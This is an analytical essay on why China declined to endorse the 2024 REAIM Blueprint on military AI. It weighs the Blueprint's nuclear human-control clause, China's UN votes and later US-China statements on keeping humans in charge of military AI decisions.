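The second REAIM summit took place in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, co-hosted by the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) that more than 90 states sent representatives to the ministerial round table and 61 supported the Blueprint. China was one of roughly 30 states that attended but did not back it, Lee reported for Reuters in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI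 use in military; China opts out*.

### What the Blueprint added

The 20-paragraph Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) is no more binding than the Call to Action, but it is more specific on four subjects.

| Subject | Call to Action (paragraph) | Blueprint (paragraph) |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | "Human oversight" (12) | "Appropriate human involvement", including measures on human control over the use of force (9) |
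| Legal review | National frameworks, with no set contents (19) | "Effective legal review procedures" (11) |
| Weapons of mass destruction | No mention | AI must not help states or terrorist groups acquire them (5) |
| Nuclear weapons | No mention | Human control and involvement in decisions to use them (5) |

The first three were probably easy for China to accept. In its 2021 paper, China had already demanded human control over weapon systems, without the qualifier "appropriate". It has also long been party to a treaty that requires legal reviews, which check whether international law allows a new weapon before an army uses it. Few governments would publicly object to keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

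The nuclear clause was more demanding. Endorsers state that it is "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" for "all actions critical ...". They add that this is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons".

The clause covers much more than the order to launch. "Informing" includes the satellites, radars and software that warn leaders of an attack, and "executing" includes the links that carry orders to missile crews. Together they make up much of a country's nuclear command, control and communications. For example, a program might sort radar signals and report twelve incoming missiles to a president, who then decides whether to fire back. If no analyst has checked the report, the program's output may in effect determine the president's decision. On a plain reading, the clause calls for a person at the warning stage too. But the Blueprint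 does not define "critical", so a government could argue that a particular program falls outside the clause.

The earlier steps are also harder to regulate. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but they have made no formal commitments even on that.

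With this clause the REAIM hosts revived an idea that the United States had dropped from its own Political Declaration ten months earlier.

In other respects the Blueprint was closer to China's stated views than the Call to Action had been. Its endorsers warn of an arms race, cite international humanitarian law and the UN Charter, and promise to help build capacity, especially in developing countries. Of these, only the promise to build capacity was in the 2023 text. China's position papers alone would have given it more reason to endorse in 2024 than in 2023.

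Chinese officials may have objected to two less prominent paragraphs. In paragraph 6, endorsers support "robust control and security measures" to keep harmful military AI from "irresponsible actors". They add that these measures should not undermine fair access to civilian AI, but a Chinese official could see the paragraph as a pretext for export controls. In paragraph 19, endorsers acknowledge other initiatives, including the US Political Declaration, which China never joined.

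### What Chinese officials said

Ma Shengkun, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), citing Xinhua, reports Ma as saying that all countries, "especially the major powers", should be prudent with military AI, respect each other's security concerns, avoid miscalculation and prevent an arms race. These positions are compatible with the Blueprint, as are Ma's recommendations for risk assessments, personnel training and "graded and specialized management".

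On 11 September, the day after the summit, a reporter from the Chinese broadcaster Dragon TV asked Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, for details of China's participation, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024). Mao said that China had sent a delegation "upon invitation" and listed its principles for governing AI, including prudence, a "people-centered approach" and multilateralism. She said that other parties had recognised these principles and that China would remain "open and constructive". Neither the question nor the answer mentioned the Blueprint. The transcript shows no follow-up. Reuters had reported China's refusal the day before, but at the press conference it asked about European companies and flooding in Vietnam.

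Global Times complained that Reuters and other foreign media had "hyped" China's refusal, but it neither disputed the report nor defended the decision.

China might be missing from the 2024 list because it did nothing. Boulanin reported that the organisers in The Hague listed every state that did not opt out. If that is right, and the organisers in Seoul asked states to opt in, China would have been on the first list and off the second without acting either time. No account of the Seoul summit describes how its list was compiled. But Chinese state media were writing about the missing endorsement within two days, and China has not added its name since, so its absence became a choice even if it began as inaction.

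### Tong Zhao's explanations

Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment suggested several possible reasons to the South China Morning Post, and APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry 'Impedes' Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the remarks. (APLN is a network of nuclear policy experts in the Asia-Pacific.)

- **Caution:** China takes part in discussions but avoids specific commitments that might "tie its hands in the future".
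- **Nuclear secrecy:** Accepting the nuclear clause could bring pressure on China to reveal more about its nuclear weapons and the systems that control them.
- **Chip controls:** China may be delaying its participation in international rules to protest US limits on its access to advanced chips.
- **Political company:** China may not want to support a mostly Western-led event organised by a US ally, or a proposition that it knows Russia opposes.

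Zhao found it hard to tell whether the nuclear clause was the main reason, because the Blueprint also contained many general commitments that China was not ready to make. Zhao added that China's nuclear experts largely support keeping AI out of decisions to authorise nuclear use.

These explanations also have to be consistent with China's endorsement of the Call to Action in 2023. The summit in The Hague was just as Western-led as the one in Seoul, and American chip controls were already in place, although Washington tightened them in October 2023. The text is what changed most between the two summits, so explanations based on its content are initially more plausible.

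### China's later record

Four later texts help to test the explanations. The Chinese votes in this table are inferences from UN records.

| Text | Main content | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolution 79/239 (2024) | Voluntary cooperation and a UN report on military AI | In favour | In favour | Against |
| UN resolution 80/58 (2025) | Informal talks in Geneva | In favour | Against | Against |
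| UN resolution 80/23 (2025) | Human control over nuclear command systems | Abstained | Against | Against |
| Pathways to Action (2026) | Principles for military AI, with no nuclear clause | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Not endorsed |

China's votes on resolution 79/239 have to be inferred because the UN's press accounts name only some of the voters. A General Assembly committee approved the draft by 165 votes to two, with six abstentions. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* names all eight states that did not vote in favour, and China is not among them. China was present, since its representative spoke at the same meeting, so it appears to have voted in favour. The full Assembly adopted the resolution by 159 votes to two, with five abstentions, on 24 December 2024. The record of that vote, the UN General Assembly's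 *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), does not list countries, so it is very likely but not certain that China voted in favour again.

The evidence for resolution 80/58 is stronger. The full Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to five, with five abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* does not list China among the countries that voted against it or abstained. China abstained on a resolution about autonomous weapons at the same meeting, so its delegation was voting.

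Resolution 80/23 passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations does not name the countries that abstained, but China was not one of the nine opponents, and RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

### Was it the nuclear clause?

In November 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China was willing to accept the basic principle in public. But their agreement covered only the decision itself, while the Blueprint also covered the steps that inform and carry it out. A government worried about secrecy could accept the narrower statement and refuse the wider one, because affirming that a leader makes the decision reveals nothing about how the government uses radars and software to inform it.

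The same agreement is also consistent with China having objected to the forum. A statement by two presidents presents China as the equal of the United States, while endorsing the Blueprint would have made it one of 62 endorsers.

China's abstention on resolution 80/23 is better evidence that the nuclear subject itself was a problem. Supporters of the resolution demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications, including systems that use AI. China could hardly have been avoiding a Western project, because the vote took place at the United Nations, the forum China says it prefers, and the United States, Britain and France all voted no. Fear of pressure for transparency or a general dislike of commitments would explain the abstention well. China may also have been deferring to Russia, which voted no.

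China was cautious about nuclear transparency long before military AI. Renshaw and Hunnicutt report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that China has long resisted American efforts to bring it into formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. That position may now be softening. On 19 November 2026 the three countries announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, though they set no timetable. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Xi's statement before the meeting did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first.

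Leaving the nuclear clause out of the Pathways to Action was not enough to win China's endorsement in A Coruña in February 2026. The document did not mention human control over nuclear use, even though the Global Commission announced in The Hague had recommended a binding agreement on it. RSIS attributes the omission to nuclear-armed states, which would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists nuclear-armed Britain, France and Pakistan as endorsers, but not China. The clause may still have mattered in 2024, because China's reasons could have changed by 2026.

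### Western hosts and Russian objections

The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored resolutions 79/239 and 80/58. China apparently supported both, so it did not reject texts simply because those two governments had sponsored them. Resolution 79/239 even included the phrase "responsible artificial intelligence in the military domain".

Russia voted against both resolutions, so China was also willing to differ from Russia on military AI. If Zhao is right that Russia opposed the principle in China's understanding with Biden, China differed from Russia again there, on a nuclear question.

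The forum may still have mattered. At the UN, every member state can amend a draft and vote on it, while the REAIM hosts decide how to run their own summits. RSIS rejects the idea that the UN process drew states away from REAIM, noting that the same governments sponsored both. That is a good argument about what the sponsors intended, but China could still have preferred the UN, accepting Dutch and Korean ideas there while declining them at the REAIM summit in Seoul.

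The UN resolutions were also much less demanding than the Blueprint, so they don't show whether this preference or caution explains China's decision. Under Resolution 79/239, states would share knowledge voluntarily and send the secretary-general their views. The main result of Resolution 80/58 was three days of talks. By 2025, the United States opposed even this. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American objection that the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime". China apparently did not share that concern.

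### Were chip controls the reason?

China has used arms control to protest about other matters before. It held nuclear arms control talks with the United States in November 2023 and then declined to continue them, citing US arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association.

In that case, however, China stated its grievance. An unexplained refusal puts little pressure on anyone, and Mao could easily have mentioned chips on 11 September. When the UN committee considered resolution 79/239 that autumn, China's representative complained that export controls seriously damaged international supply chains, but China apparently still voted for the resolution. Anger over chips may have made Beijing less willing to do the hosts a favour in Seoul, but later cases can be explained without it.

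### Keeping its options open

Of the possible explanations, China's caution about specific commitments fits the most evidence. China apparently voted for the two UN resolutions that mainly arranged further discussion. In the same session, it abstained on a resolution on human control over nuclear command systems and on one on autonomous weapons that encouraged work on elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It also declined to endorse either of the REAIM documents that followed the Call to Action.

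The hosts presented the Blueprint as a move beyond discussion. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that the previous year had been about "shared understanding" and that states were now moving "more towards action". Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR called the document an incremental step but warned, in the same report, that going "too fast, too soon" could make many countries unwilling to engage.

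One difficulty with this explanation is that the Blueprint committed endorsers to very little. Only three of its paragraphs open with the word "commit", and those cover further dialogue or help with building capacity. A cautious government could have endorsed it at little risk, as 61 did. "Caution" can also explain almost any refusal after the fact. The explanation is more convincing when combined with the nuclear clause, which was the most specific part of the document and the most likely to lead to questions about Chinese systems.

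This caution is not unique to China. Perry World House says that one of the general obstacles to agreements on AI and nuclear risk is the wish to stay flexible while adopting a new technology. The United States endorsed the Blueprint but later voted against both of the 2025 UN resolutions on military AI and did not join the Pathways to Action.

The American absence in 2026 makes China's choice there more informative. Of the 85 states that attended, 45 are on Spain's list of endorsers. China did not join them, though it could easily have done so and presented itself as more responsible than Washington. That would have been tempting if its main aim was to compete with the United States over norms. Perhaps it did not want to accept principles that its main rival had refused, or perhaps it had lost interest in REAIM.

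China has continued to discuss AI directly with the United States. In September 2026 Xi and Donald Trump agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed.

US treasury secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account the next day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These standards differ because many military decisions do not launch a major action. Bessent also mentioned "other safeguards" without describing them, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

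The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is less specific. Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI safety and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua attributes these remarks to Xi alone and does not mention military decisions.

If Bessent's version is right, China accepted a principle on military AI in the same week that the US Commerce Department further restricted its access to advanced chips, which would count against the protest explanation. If Xinhua's is more accurate, China only repeated a general position. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. A promise this vague would leave China's military options open, so even Bessent's version is compatible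 with the caution Zhao described.
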